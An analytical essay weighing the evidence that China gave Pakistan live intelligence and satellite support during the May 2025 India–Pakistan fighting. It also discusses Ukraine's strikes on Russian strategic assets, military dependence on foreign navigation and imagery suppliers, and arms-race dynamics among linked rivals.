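The known nuclear signals were mostly verbal. Pakistan tested the Abdali, a short-range ballistic missile, on 3 May. On 10 May its military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister then denied that one had taken place or was planned. Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". No public evidence shows that either side moved warheads. This fits the pattern in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, where the former Indian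 diplomat Rakesh Sood writes that the two countries tend to use "rhetorical noise" to make a crisis look dangerous, without raising their alert levels.

Some Indian strikes could still have looked like counterforce. Nur Khan is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, the custodian of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India also had to deny rumours that it had hit Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site.

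### What China is said to have done

Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, then India's deputy chief of army staff, made the central claim at an industry event in New Delhi on 4 July 2025. He said that during talks between the Indian and Pakistani armies' directors of military operations, Pakistan said it knew a certain Indian "vector" was primed and asked India to pull it back. Singh concluded that Pakistan was getting "live inputs" from China. He did not say how India knew this, according to *China helped Pakistan with 'live inputs' in conflict with India*, a Reuters report in Arab News.

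In Indian military usage, a vector is anything that carries a weapon to its target. The Tribune (2025) took Singh to mean missiles, but the word could also cover aircraft. If his account is accurate, Pakistan knew or guessed that a particular Indian weapon was ready. It could have learned this from China, its own radars, intercepted radio traffic or an agent, or it could have been bluffing.

Singh was also responsible for the army's future equipment, which gave him a reason to stress China's role. He used the episode to argue that India had to move fast on surveillance and communications (The Week, *China used India-Pak conflict as 'live lab'*, 2025). This motive does not make his claim about China false.

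In May 2025, the head of CENJOWS, an Indian defence think tank, made an earlier claim that China had helped Pakistan reorganise its radars and air defences and adjust its satellite coverage of India in the two weeks after the Pahalgam attack. Defence Security Asia, a defence news website, treated the account as uncorroborated and noted that the Indian government had not commented, though such advice would be natural because the supplier of a radar knows its blind spots. The head of India's space industry association told the magazine Defstrat that open sources suggested Pakistan may have received live feeds from three Chinese satellite networks, but he added "if true".

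The best evidence of Chinese help concerns engineers. In May 2026 Chinese state television interviewed Zhang Heng, who works for the Chengdu institute that designs China's J-10 fighter. He said he had provided technical support in Pakistan during the fighting. His account is firsthand, and a state broadcaster is unlikely to have aired it against Beijing's wishes. But the broadcaster had an interest in promoting Chinese aircraft, and keeping fighters in working order is different from supplying intelligence.

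Many later articles rely on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the U.S. Congress. Its *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) says that Pakistan "reportedly leveraged Chinese intelligence". The endnotes cite press reports, including the Reuters article about Singh's speech, and a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. The commission therefore lent its authority to Singh's claim without adding new evidence. It also thought that calling the conflict a "proxy war" might overstate China's role as an instigator.

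The errata to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) corrected other passages about the conflict but did not change the one on live inputs. They withdrew statements, attributed to French intelligence, about a Chinese disinformation campaign, and corrected which fighter the report said China was promoting.

The commission's next report, published on 18 November 2026, made more cautious claims about intelligence. IANS's *US report flags China's military assistance to Pakistan during Operation Sindoor* (2026) quotes it as saying that Indian officials asserted Pakistan "may have received" real-time satellite imagery or other intelligence. The report also cited Zhang's interview and a Chinese survey ship that reportedly entered the Bay of Bengal in May 2025. The ship could have monitored Indian forces, but the bay is on the opposite side of India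 from Pakistan.

The 2026 report also cites testimony by Sameer Lalwani, who wrote *A Threshold Alliance*, that the most sophisticated cyberattacks on Indian networks were "traced back to Chinese soil". According to Outlook India's *China Pakistan Military Support During Operation Sindoor* (2026), the commission could not independently establish who was responsible. Lalwani had also told the commission in February 2026 that Pakistan was effectively receiving live inputs from Beijing (South Asian Herald, 2026). Singh had already made the phrase "live inputs" famous, so Lalwani's testimony is probably not independent confirmation.

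Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, rejected the claims of outside help as "factually incorrect", according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan army chief dismisses ‘factually incorrect’ claims of external input*. Shaikh (2025), writing for a Pakistani think tank, argued that the commission had exaggerated China's role to play down a Pakistani victory, and that an arms supplier does not deserve credit for a buyer's strategy. Pakistan's leaders have an obvious interest in claiming that credit for themselves.

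China's position is less clear. The commission reads the foreign ministry's answers as neither confirming nor denying involvement. Arab News' *China ‘leveraged’ May India–Pakistan war to showcase weapons* says Chinese diplomats denied any direct operational role. Both accounts could be right, since a government can deny taking part in operations without saying whether it shared images.

| Claim | Main public support | Grade |
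|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineers gave technical support in Pakistan | First-hand account on Chinese state television | Strong |
| China passed on live information about Indian weapons | One Indian general's account of talks between the two armies | Plausible but unproven |
| China helped to reorganise Pakistan's radars | Statement by the head of an Indian think tank | Weak |
| China adjusted satellite coverage for Pakistan | The same statement; orbital data published in 2026 | Moderate for the adjustment, weak for its purpose |
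| Major cyberattacks came from China | Expert testimony | Weak |

### Satellites that changed orbit

The orbital data come from Digantara, an Indian company that tracks objects in space. In November 2026 the news site ThePrint published Digantara's analysis of 1,332 Chinese objects, 190 of which manoeuvred at least once between 15 and 30 April 2025. Digantara singled out 37 manoeuvres as unusual because they increased coverage of Pahalgam and other places in the region, according to Free Press Journal's *Pahalgam Terror Attack* (2026). Digantara also examined the days of fighting in May.

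| Satellite | Date in 2025 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yaogan-35 01A | 16 April | Changed its orbit, which doubled its passes over Pahalgam |
| Yaogan-39 01B and 01C | 22 April, after the killings | Manoeuvred 45 minutes apart, which gave them more views of Kashmir |
| Yaogan-43 01G | 7 May | Changed its orbital drift, which extended its passes over Indian bases |
| Gaofen-11, Ningxia-14 and Yaogan-30 | 10–11 May | Covered the coast of Gujarat in western India |

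A small manoeuvre can improve a satellite's view of a place. At a height of 500 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. Raising it by one kilometre makes each orbit about 1.2 seconds longer, so after a day it is about 19 seconds late. In those 19 seconds, the Earth's rotation carries Pahalgam about 7 kilometres east. After six days, the satellite's path over the ground has moved by more than 40 kilometres.

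Operators make similar manoeuvres to counter atmospheric drag, avoid collisions or keep satellites in formation. The two Yaogan-39 satellites belong to the same group of three, so their operators may have been adjusting the formation.

With so many satellites involved, coincidence is also likely. Thirty-seven unusual manoeuvres in 16 days averages 2.3 a day. If they happened at random, there would be at least one on about nine days out of ten, so it is not surprising that some fell on the day of the attack. The figures are also hard to interpret, because Business Today's *Chinese satellites altered orbits before Pahalgam attack, increased surveillance opportunities* gives 37 both as the total of unusual manoeuvres and as the number of manoeuvres on 29 April alone, followed by 31 on 30 April. The daily figures presumably include routine manoeuvres. A count for a quiet fortnight would show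 whether any of these numbers was high.

Digantara's data show only that the satellites had more opportunities to record targets. Even a deliberate manoeuvre would show only that China was interested in the area. Before an image could help a Pakistani commander, the satellite had to record the target, a ground station had to receive the data, analysts had to interpret them and a Chinese official had to approve their release.

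China also had its own reasons to watch the fighting. Its disputed border with India is less than 300 kilometres east of Pahalgam. Indian crews would have switched on radars they often keep silent, and China could record the signals for use in a future war of its own. The Hindustan Times' *The final frontier as the new battlefield* makes this point about Gujarat and says nobody knows whether China shared what it collected.

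The manoeuvres add little evidence that China shared intelligence. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that China did or did not share. If China would have moved its satellites in 90 percent of cases where it was sharing, and in 80 percent of cases where it was watching only for itself, then by Bayes' rule the manoeuvres raise the probability of sharing from 50 to about 53 percent.

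The Gujarat findings are also limited because much of the period that Digantara identified came after the ceasefire began on the afternoon of 10 May, and most of the fighting had taken place further north. Business Today's *3 Chinese satellites kept watch on Gujarat coast during Operation Sindoor* gives Gaofen-11's resolution as 0.8 metres, enough to identify ships and aircraft at ports and air bases. The other two satellites detect radio and radar signals. The three satellites could have helped Pakistan prepare for a second round of fighting, but they could also have been recording India's defences for China.

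China rejected the report on 30 November 2026. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the allegation linking Chinese satellites to the terrorist attack a fabrication, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reports of satellite activity during Pahalgam terror attack are 'ill-motivated'* (2026). Digantara had not established such a link. According to Outlook India, the denial also covered the surveillance of Indian bases during the fighting, but Guo, as quoted, did not mention it or say whether China passed data to Pakistan. India's foreign ministry said only that it had taken note of the reports.

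### How a live feed changes a crisis

Up-to-date intelligence makes limited strikes more effective. Suppose a Pakistani commander has 12 missiles, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and an Indian air base has 12 parking bays, three of them occupied. Without a recent image, firing one missile at each bay would destroy 1.5 aircraft on average. If the commander knows which bays are occupied, firing two missiles at each of the three would destroy 2.25 on average. Half as many missiles would destroy 50 percent more aircraft, provided the aircraft did not move before the missiles arrived.

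The results of the May 2025 conflict show little of this effect. Pakistan's greatest success was in the air on 7 May, when its crews used Chinese-made fighters and missiles. Satellites might have warned them that Indian aircraft were getting ready, but only radars could guide missiles to fighters in flight. Pakistan's strikes on ground targets seem to have gone worse. India struck deep into Pakistan and defended itself well against similar attacks, according to the summary of Clary's paper in QOSHE's *India Performed Creditably In May 2025 India-Pakistan War, Says Stimson Centre Analyst* (2026).

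Asianet News' Kannada-language article *ಭಾರತ-ಚೀನಾ ಬಾಹ್ಯಾಕಾಶ ಪೈಪೋಟಿ* says that China was unable to help Pakistan locate India's S-400 air defences. An Indian source in the article says that China has four to five times as many space assets as India, and that its satellites in high orbits can watch India constantly but at low resolution. Pakistan says it destroyed part of an S-400 system at the Adampur air base. India denies this, and Modi posed there in front of a launcher three days after the ceasefire. Indian and Pakistani officials have an equal interest in claiming success, but no public evidence shows that Chinese images led to a major successful strike.

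A live feed can also reveal preparations to use a weapon. In Singh's account, the only detailed example, Pakistan responded by asking India to stand down, which is safer than attacking the weapon before India could use it. But India would also have learned that its weapon was exposed, which might tempt a commander to fire it before losing it. The same information could cause panic in a worse crisis, because an image can show a missile ready for launch without showing what warhead it carries or whether anyone has ordered its use.

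Live help from a partner makes it harder to tell who is fighting. Singh said that India had faced two adversaries, with Pakistan as the "front face", and also complained about Turkish drones and the people who came with them. Zhang's interview confirms that Chinese engineers were in Pakistan while India was bombing its air bases. India might not have known they were there, but if an Indian missile had killed some of them, Beijing would have had to decide whether to respond.

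The conflict did not spread. There is no public report that India attacked Chinese personnel or Chinese-operated equipment, and Singh made his accusation only after the fighting. By early September Modi had visited China for the first time since a deadly border clash in 2020, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission's 2026 report concluded that China had been able to strengthen Pakistan without entering the fighting directly, according to DNA's *Did China support Pakistan during Operation Sindoor to suppress India's rise?* (2026). India also benefited from keeping its rivalries with China and Pakistan separate, because it avoided a second front.

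A supplier's satellites may become targets if the rival thinks they are guiding attacks. India destroyed one of its own satellites in low orbit with a missile in 2019, but nothing suggests that it attacked or jammed Chinese satellites in 2025. India would have gained little by shooting one down, because the Hindustan Times cites a count of more than 510 Chinese intelligence and reconnaissance satellites, and losing one would reduce that number by only about 0.2 percent. The debris could also damage Indian satellites, and China might retaliate. Jamming a satellite's link to the ground would be more likely because it is easier to reverse and to deny.

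The risk is greater for a small supplier. *Checkmate?* (2026), by the British think tank RUSI, reports that in late May 2026 four Russian military satellites moved into the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a Finnish company's radar satellite that provides images to Ukraine. Russia may have been preparing to inspect, jam or threaten the satellite, or may only have wanted to worry Ukraine's partners. As with China's satellites over Kashmir, the manoeuvre shows that the operators were interested but not what they intended.

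### Whether better information kept the fighting limited

A feed could also have calmed Pakistan's leaders by showing them that India was not massing tanks for an invasion. Neither army attempted a large ground offensive, and the fighting stopped after four days. A commander who knows which parking bays to aim at, as in the earlier example, can also do the intended damage with fewer missiles and less risk of hitting something else.

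That is consistent with the calming view but is weak evidence for it. Pakistan has its own satellites and can watch much of the border by other means, so it might have known that no invasion was coming even if China sent nothing. The fighting also grew more intense until the last day. Both countries hit targets deeper in each other's territory than at any time in 50 years, so if they showed restraint, it was not in their choice of targets.

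Other explanations for the ceasefire have more support. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, draws on the idea of "mutual confidence", in which each side trusts the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange. That confidence is based on fear of nuclear war. Both governments could also claim success by 10 May, Pakistan for shooting down aircraft and India for striking air bases. Sood thinks India and Pakistan usually need outsiders to help them back down without losing face, because they do not use their own channels for dialogue in a crisis.

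Good information may have made it easier for leaders to accept a ceasefire, since they could check that the other side was observing it. But a partner trying to help win a battle will share different images from one trying to calm the recipient. Pictures of empty assembly areas would reassure Pakistan, while pictures of occupied air bases would help it attack. It is not publicly known which kind China sent, if it sent any.

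### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has gone further than India did in 2025 by hitting equipment with an undisputed role in its rival's nuclear forces. On the night of 22–23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck the Voronezh missile-warning radar site at Armavir in southern Russia, and commercial satellite images showed damage. A few days later, a drone attacked another Voronezh radar near Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometres from the front, but the extent of the damage there is unclear.

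A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the radars monitored Ukraine's aerial weapons, but an American official told the paper that the radars had not supported Russia's war. The American official added that Russia might think Ukraine was undermining Russia's ability to deter the United States.

Because of the Earth's curve, Ukraine's argument is plausible for the radar at Armavir but not for the one at Orsk. The American ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea climb to about 50 kilometres. Crimea is about 550 kilometres from Armavir, so a missile there rises above the radar's horizon at a height of about 18 kilometres. At Orsk's distance from the front, it would have to climb above roughly 120 kilometres, which is higher than ATACMS missiles reach.

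No public evidence shows that Western intelligence guided these attacks. The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers in Germany had regularly given Ukraine the coordinates of Russian targets, so intelligence sharing in general is well established. But Ukraine did not need that help to locate the radars, which are huge, fixed buildings that anyone can find on commercial satellite images. Washington's objection also suggests that it had not approved the strikes.

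Russia made no publicly visible change to its nuclear alert level afterwards. It had begun an exercise with tactical nuclear weapons on 21 May, but had announced it two weeks earlier, so the exercise was not a response to the attacks. Russia's 2020 deterrence policy already allowed nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Damage to a warning radar could arguably have met that condition, but Russia did not invoke it.

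In November 2024, Russia changed its declared nuclear policy to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state participates in or supports it. This was a warning to the governments that supply Ukraine with weapons and intelligence. Russian officials linked the change mainly to strikes with Western long-range missiles, and no public statement links it specifically to the radars.

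On 1 June 2025 Ukraine carried out a larger attack, this time on bombers, which it calls Operation Spiderweb. Drones flew out of lorries parked near several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine's security service said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia admitted that some aircraft had caught fire and said it would repair them. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and which Russia has also used for conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities.

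Ukraine said it had planned the operation alone for 18 months, and the White House said Ukraine had not told Trump beforehand. The Russian ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, argued that such an attack needed geospatial data that only Britain and the United States possessed. His argument is unconvincing because commercial satellites regularly photograph bombers parked in the open. Ukraine needed recent information because bombers move between bases, but it could have bought images or used its own agents. Ukraine's security service said AI took over guiding drones that lost their radio link, which would have reduced the need for live foreign help during the attack.

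Trump said that Vladimir Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. Russia then fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, as it had done before, and moved some bombers to more distant bases. It gave no public sign of preparing nuclear weapons.

Russia could safely wait in both cases because it still had other warning radars, more than 300 land-based intercontinental missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, and because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Neither condition would hold in South Asia. Outside analysts estimate that Pakistan has about 36 nuclear-capable aircraft, so losing ten would remove more than a quarter of them. Pakistani leaders would also have to consider that India could attack the rest of their deterrent with nuclear weapons, perhaps within minutes.

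## Dependence on the supplier

A recipient that uses a partner's satellites, equipment or intelligence needs that partner to keep providing them. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. Many Indians believe the United States also denied India GPS during a war in 1999. No public record confirms this, but the belief helped persuade India to build its own navigation satellites. Dependence can make a recipient more cautious, because the supplier can threaten to cut it off, or hastier, because it may want to act before it is cut off.

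### How a supplier can let a recipient down

| Action | How the supplier does it | When the recipient would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Withholds encryption keys or closes accounts | At once |
| Degrade a signal | Adds errors to the broadcast | Soon, by checking against a known position |
| Delay or blur images | Holds back or edits each picture | Perhaps never |
| Withhold spare parts or updates | Stops deliveries | Over months |
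| Tamper | Hides a fault or sends false data | Perhaps only in a war |
| Watch the recipient | Collects data from its own equipment | Perhaps never |

Encrypted receivers generally need new keys from time to time, so a supplier can shut out one country without affecting others. Degrading an open signal is less selective. *GPS SA Event QAs*, an American government document, says that the errors Washington added to civilian GPS were within about 100 metres horizontally for 95 percent of readings. If the errors followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, half of the readings were within about 48 metres (the CEP). Washington suspended the practice in September 1990 to support its own forces in the Gulf, resumed it in July 1991 and ended it in May 2000. It later decided to buy satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, but it can still jam the open signal over a war zone.

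Delaying images gives the supplier finer control. If China passed pictures to Pakistan two hours late, Pakistan could not use them to attack a moving Indian launcher but could still see whether tanks were gathering at the border.

Governments can also stop private firms from selling images, a power known as shutter control. CENJOWS warns that India's forces, which use images from Planet, Maxar, BlackSky and Airbus, could lose access to high-resolution images during a border crisis with China.

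There is much less evidence of tampering. Sewall and colleagues warn that Chinese-made receivers and ground stations could contain malicious code, but they call their analysis of such threats speculative. They cite a report that computer systems the Chinese company Huawei installed at the African Union's headquarters sent confidential data to China every day between 2012 and 2017. China and Huawei have denied spying there.

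A launcher that used BeiDou's messaging service would reveal its position to China, whereas a missile that only receives BeiDou signals reveals nothing. Sewall and colleagues report that more than 50,000 Chinese fishing boats have the service, but that it cannot yet handle enough messages for mass surveillance. That limit would not protect Pakistan's mobile launchers if they used the service, because there are far fewer launchers than fishing boats.

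### The Kargil story

In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied heights above the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian writers have often repeated the claim that the United States denied India GPS during the 74-day war that followed. CENJOWS presented this as fact in July 2026 and wrote that the refusal had severely impeded India's targeting.

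Accounts differ on what the United States refused India during the Kargil war. ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS* reports that India asked for GPS data on enemy locations. This cannot be literally true, because GPS gives a receiver its own position and cannot detect Pakistani soldiers. India may have asked for satellite images, and later writers may have confused these with GPS data. CENJOWS says that Washington withheld the precise military signal, while others suggest that it cut off GPS in the region.

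Lele (2016), an analyst at India's main defence research institute, found no official public information about any denial, only a few media references. Gopalaswamy (2020), in *Why India Decided To Develop Its Own 'GPS'*, repeats the story but notes that there is no official record. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes the story to a Times of India article from April 2014, almost 15 years after the war.

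A regional shutdown is the least likely version of events. The American government states in *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* that it has never deactivated the system since declaring it operational in 1995, and that users who constantly record the signals would have noticed an interruption. The government is the accused party, but outsiders can check the recordings. Indian pilots also used GPS during the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) describes MiG-21 crews bombing at night with stopwatches and GPS receivers, and credits GPS-aided bombing from safer heights with much of the improvement in India's results.

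India did have to use the degraded signal, like other civilian users. Even with no other source of error, a bomb with a navigation CEP of 48 metres would have had a 3 percent chance of landing within 10 metres of a bunker. A CEP of 10 metres would have raised the chance to 50 percent. A refusal to share the encrypted signal would therefore have mattered, and it would have left no trace in the recordings. Such a refusal is plausible, since it would have been routine for a country that was not an American ally, but it is undocumented.

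Sewall and colleagues cite a similar account from a retired Chinese general, who said that a GPS disruption made China lose track of missiles it fired during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. He called this an "unforgettable humiliation" that convinced China to build BeiDou. The United States says it has never switched GPS off, which contradicts his account too, unless the cause was local jamming.

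### India's own navigation system

The belief that Washington had denied India GPS influenced Indian policy whether or not it was true. S. Ramakrishnan, who directed one of India's main space centres, called denying such services in a conflict "a way of arm twisting", according to the Chennai Centre for China Studies. But India first looked for another supplier. Gopalaswamy writes that it offered to contribute to Europe's Galileo in return for military-grade data, but the talks failed over India's concerns about China's involvement and about who else would get the data. Russia then offered GLONASS data but withheld the codes that precision missiles needed. It apparently agreed to share them only in 2010.

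India approved its own satellite navigation system, now called NavIC, in May 2006, seven years after the Kargil war. The delay suggests that the failed negotiations were a more immediate reason than the war. NavIC was to have seven satellites covering India and the area up to 1,500 kilometres beyond it, with an encrypted service for military users. The satellites are high in the sky as seen from India, so their signals should reach deep Himalayan valleys better than those of GPS.

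India's NavIC satellite navigation system was due by December 2011 but was still not operational in June 2017, and India's state auditor blamed "sheer administrative laxity", according to Deccan Herald's *Laxity delays Isro's NAVIC programme*. Imported Swiss atomic clocks failed on several satellites. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) counts failures or partial failures in six of the 11 satellites launched by early 2026.

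On 13 March 2026, the last working clock failed on one of the four satellites that could still provide positions for NavIC, India's satellite navigation system. This left three, one fewer than NavIC needs to work on its own, as the government acknowledged in parliament in July. India launched a replacement, NVS-03, on 30 October and put it into service on 3 December. Dar reports in *Isro says NavIC positioning services restored as NVS-03 goes operational* that this restored the minimum of four.

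The almost nine-month outage had little immediate military effect because nearly all modern military receivers also use foreign systems, according to The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India's national security and defence preparedness* (2026). NavIC's timing service, which keeps radars and data links synchronised, continued to work. But India could no longer find positions without any foreign signal. Lele told ThePrint during the outage that India's military relied on GPS and GLONASS (*India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years*, 2026).

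NavIC still has no spare satellite. Suppose each satellite has a 10 percent chance of failing within a year, and India launches no replacements. The chance that at least one of the four fails, and that NavIC again stops working on its own, is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, or 34%

With seven satellites, at least four would have to fail, and the chance of that would be only about 0.3 percent. In August the government described plans for three more launches to complete the seven but gave no dates, ThePrint reported.

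Even a national navigation system can depend on foreign suppliers. India's NVS-03 satellite carries imported clocks as well as an Indian one, according to EdexLive's *Four satellites now power India's NavIC system as ISRO operationalises NVS-03* (2026), although CENJOWS writes that Indian-made clocks have ended the reliance on imports. A clock supplier cannot switch off satellites already in orbit, so this dependence is much less dangerous in a crisis than dependence on a foreign signal.

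### The pause in American help to Ukraine

In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States suspended three kinds of help.

| Help | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Military aid | 3 March | 11 March |
| Intelligence | By 5 March | 11 March |
| Commercial images through an American government programme | By 7 March | 12 March |

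The pause in U.S. intelligence sharing affected information that Ukraine used to warn of Russian drone and missile strikes, according to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info* (2025), which cites the New York Times. A senior Ukrainian official told the Times that the pause would also make it harder to strike Russian forces, but that Ukraine still had other satellite images.

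The American company Maxar said that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that distributes commercial images ordered by the American government. The government's mapping agency confirmed this, according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). Ukraine's space centre acknowledged in *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images* (2025) that the country had used the images to target sites in Russia and near the front. Maxar had contracts with dozens of other countries and said that each customer decided how to share its data, so Ukraine may still have been able to get the company's images from other customers.

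No published figure isolates the effect of losing American intelligence. The US European Command told a Pentagon inspector general that the eight-day aid halt had a "tangible effect" on the conflict. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the halt also caused lasting delays to deliveries, including artillery ammunition and fuses for precision weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025) describes civilians and soldiers suffering without American intelligence. But Russia also attacked before and after the pause, so accounts from that week cannot show how much damage American warnings would have prevented.

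The pressure seems to have changed Ukraine's position. In a joint statement on 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire and the United States said it would resume its help. But Russia did not accept the ceasefire, and the European Command concluded that the halt in help had made it harder to end the fighting. A cut-off can make the recipient more willing to compromise while giving its rival less reason to do so.

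### Restraint or haste

China could use Pakistan's dependence to prevent escalation, for example by warning that it would stop supplying images if Pakistan attacked Indian missile bases. The United States could do the same with India. CENJOWS cites critics who fear that closer integration with American systems will bring Washington into India's decision-making. There is no public evidence that either supplier has made such a threat in a South Asian crisis.

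Sewall and colleagues argue that BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, removed a possible source of American leverage over China in a conflict and gave China more freedom of military action. They add that it may increase the incentive to attack American and allied navigation satellites. A state with its own system has less to lose from disrupting GPS than a state whose forces depend on it.

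The opposite danger is that a recipient acts early because it expects to lose access. Suppose a conventional missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying a parked launcher with a partner's jam-resistant signal, a 0.7 percent chance under jamming without that signal, and a 27 percent chance with a home-made backup. The table shows the missile's average chance of success if the recipient waits, for different probabilities of a cut-off.

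| Chance of a cut-off while waiting | Success without a backup | Success with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 48% |
| 30% | 35% | 43% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% |

If the recipient fires at once, the chance is 50 percent. When a cut-off is 60 percent likely, waiting therefore lowers that chance by 30 percentage points without a backup but only 14 with one. A supplier that threatens an immediate cut-off during a crisis may provoke the attack it wants to prevent. Withholding spare parts puts less time pressure on the recipient because its aircraft can keep flying for a while, but the restraint may therefore come too late.

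Losing access could also tempt the rival to act. If India learned that Pakistan had just lost its satellite images, Indian commanders might see a temporary advantage. A supplier could reduce both risks by withholding the data needed for attacks while still providing warnings and pictures of the border. The American pause, by contrast, affected strike warnings as well as targeting.

A recipient can also keep separate systems for its nuclear forces. It might use a partner's signal for conventional missiles but rely on its own inertial guidance, radios and codes for nuclear ones. Nuclear retaliation against cities needs little accuracy, so doing without the partner's signal matters less than it would for conventional strikes. If all the other communication links come from one supplier, adding even a poor domestic radio link greatly reduces the chance of losing all contact. With its deterrent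 secure, the recipient would have less reason to act early, but the supplier could no longer restrain the recipient's nuclear use by cutting access.

### What hedging costs

| Hedge | Main benefit | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers for several constellations | Replace a signal that one supplier withdraws | One jammer may block several |
| Inertial guidance | Needs no outside signal | Errors grow during flight; precise instruments are expensive |
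| Domestic navigation satellites | No foreign government can switch them off | High cost, long delays and constant replacement |
| Domestic imaging satellites | The state chooses what to photograph and when | Many satellites needed for frequent images |
| More than one supplier | One cut-off does not stop everything | Separate training and spare parts; systems may not work together |

Receivers that use several satellite navigation constellations are the cheapest hedge, because ordinary commercial chips already support them. They also help to detect tampering. A receiver that compares three systems can reject one whose position differs from the other two, but with only two systems it cannot identify which is wrong. Because the systems broadcast on similar frequencies, these receivers protect better against an unreliable supplier than against a rival's jamming.

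Satellites are much more expensive. NavIC's approved cost rose from 14.2 billion rupees in 2006 to 32.6 billion by 2014, according to The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*. India's planned network of 52 surveillance satellites will cost about 270 billion rupees ($3.2 billion), more than eight times NavIC's 2014 figure, without adjusting for inflation. CENJOWS says the network is due to be completed in 2029, so India will need foreign images for several more years.

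India has also spread its purchases among several suppliers, which creates other problems. CENJOWS estimates that 60–70 percent of India's military equipment is still of Russian origin, and reports American fears that linking such equipment to American networks could expose secret data. Pakistan has concentrated on China, which makes its systems easier to connect but leaves it more exposed if China withdraws support. Buying from Chinese companies does not guarantee discretion either, since one of them, MizarVision, published images of Pakistani bases.

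## Arms racing among linked rivals

India is building its own satellites partly so that no supplier can cut it off, but Pakistan and China still have to plan for them. A partner's help in one rivalry can lead to new weapons in another because the rivalries in southern Asia overlap. India prepares for war with both Pakistan and China, while China prepares mainly for war with the United States.

### The chain of rivals

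The chain of reactions usually starts in Washington. American officials justified a recent arms deal with India partly as a way to counter China, according to the Center for International Policy's *Arms Without Leverage*. Pakistan has to assume that India could use the same equipment against it, so it seeks equipment to counter India's. China supplies much of this, and it benefits when India has to keep forces on two borders. India then faces a better-armed Pakistan and has more reason to turn to the United States. South Asian Voices' *U.S.-China Strategic Competition and the Resulting Arms Race in South Asia* argues that Washington and Beijing could unintentionally worsen the competition between India and Pakistan in this way.

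Political scientists call it a security trilemma when a step that a state takes to defend itself against one rival makes a third state feel less secure. The scholar Gregory Koblentz applied the term to China, India and Pakistan in *How to keep future cold wars cold* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). He also cited American missile defence, which Washington aimed at Iran and North Korea but which alarmed Russia and China.

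When India arms against China, the sensors it acquires also threaten Pakistan, more than most weapons do. A satellite in a near-polar orbit that photographs western China will also pass over Pakistan, and a patrol aircraft that can follow a Chinese submarine can follow a Pakistani one. In contrast, an Indian mountain division in the Himalayas takes weeks to move to the Pakistani border.

Pakistan's longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, involves almost every link in the chain. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to run Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, has said that Pakistan chose its range of 2,750 kilometres to reach India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might base weapons. The islands lie near the entrance to the Strait of Malacca, which carries much of China's trade, so India has good reasons to build bases there that have little to do with Pakistan. China reportedly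 supplied the missile's launch vehicle (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, 2025). In December 2024 a senior American official warned that Pakistan's work on still larger missiles could eventually let it strike the United States. Pakistan rejected the allegation.

### Richardson's equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race between two states with a pair of equations. Adding a term s for a partner's transfers to the first state gives

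dx/dt = ky − ax + g + s

dy/dt = kx − ay + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The constant k measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and the constant a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

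Take a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Without a transfer, both sides settle at 20, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. If a partner supplies the first state at a rate of 3, the levels stop changing when

x = 0.5y + 13 and y = 0.5x + 10

which gives x = 24 and y = 22. The first state ends up 4 higher, more than the transfer itself, because it also responds to the second state's response. A third state that reacts only to the second, with the same k, a and grievance, goes from 20 to 21.

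If Pakistan is the first state, India the second and China the third, China's help to Pakistan leads India to arm, which then leads China to arm a little more against India. If the United States matched China's help by supplying India at a rate of 3, India and Pakistan would both settle at an arms level of 26, as evenly matched as at the start but more heavily armed.

These results hold only if the transfer continues. A single delivery of 3 would raise the first state to 23, but both states would then drift back to 20. In this respect, s is more like a data feed or a navigation signal than the sale of one radar.

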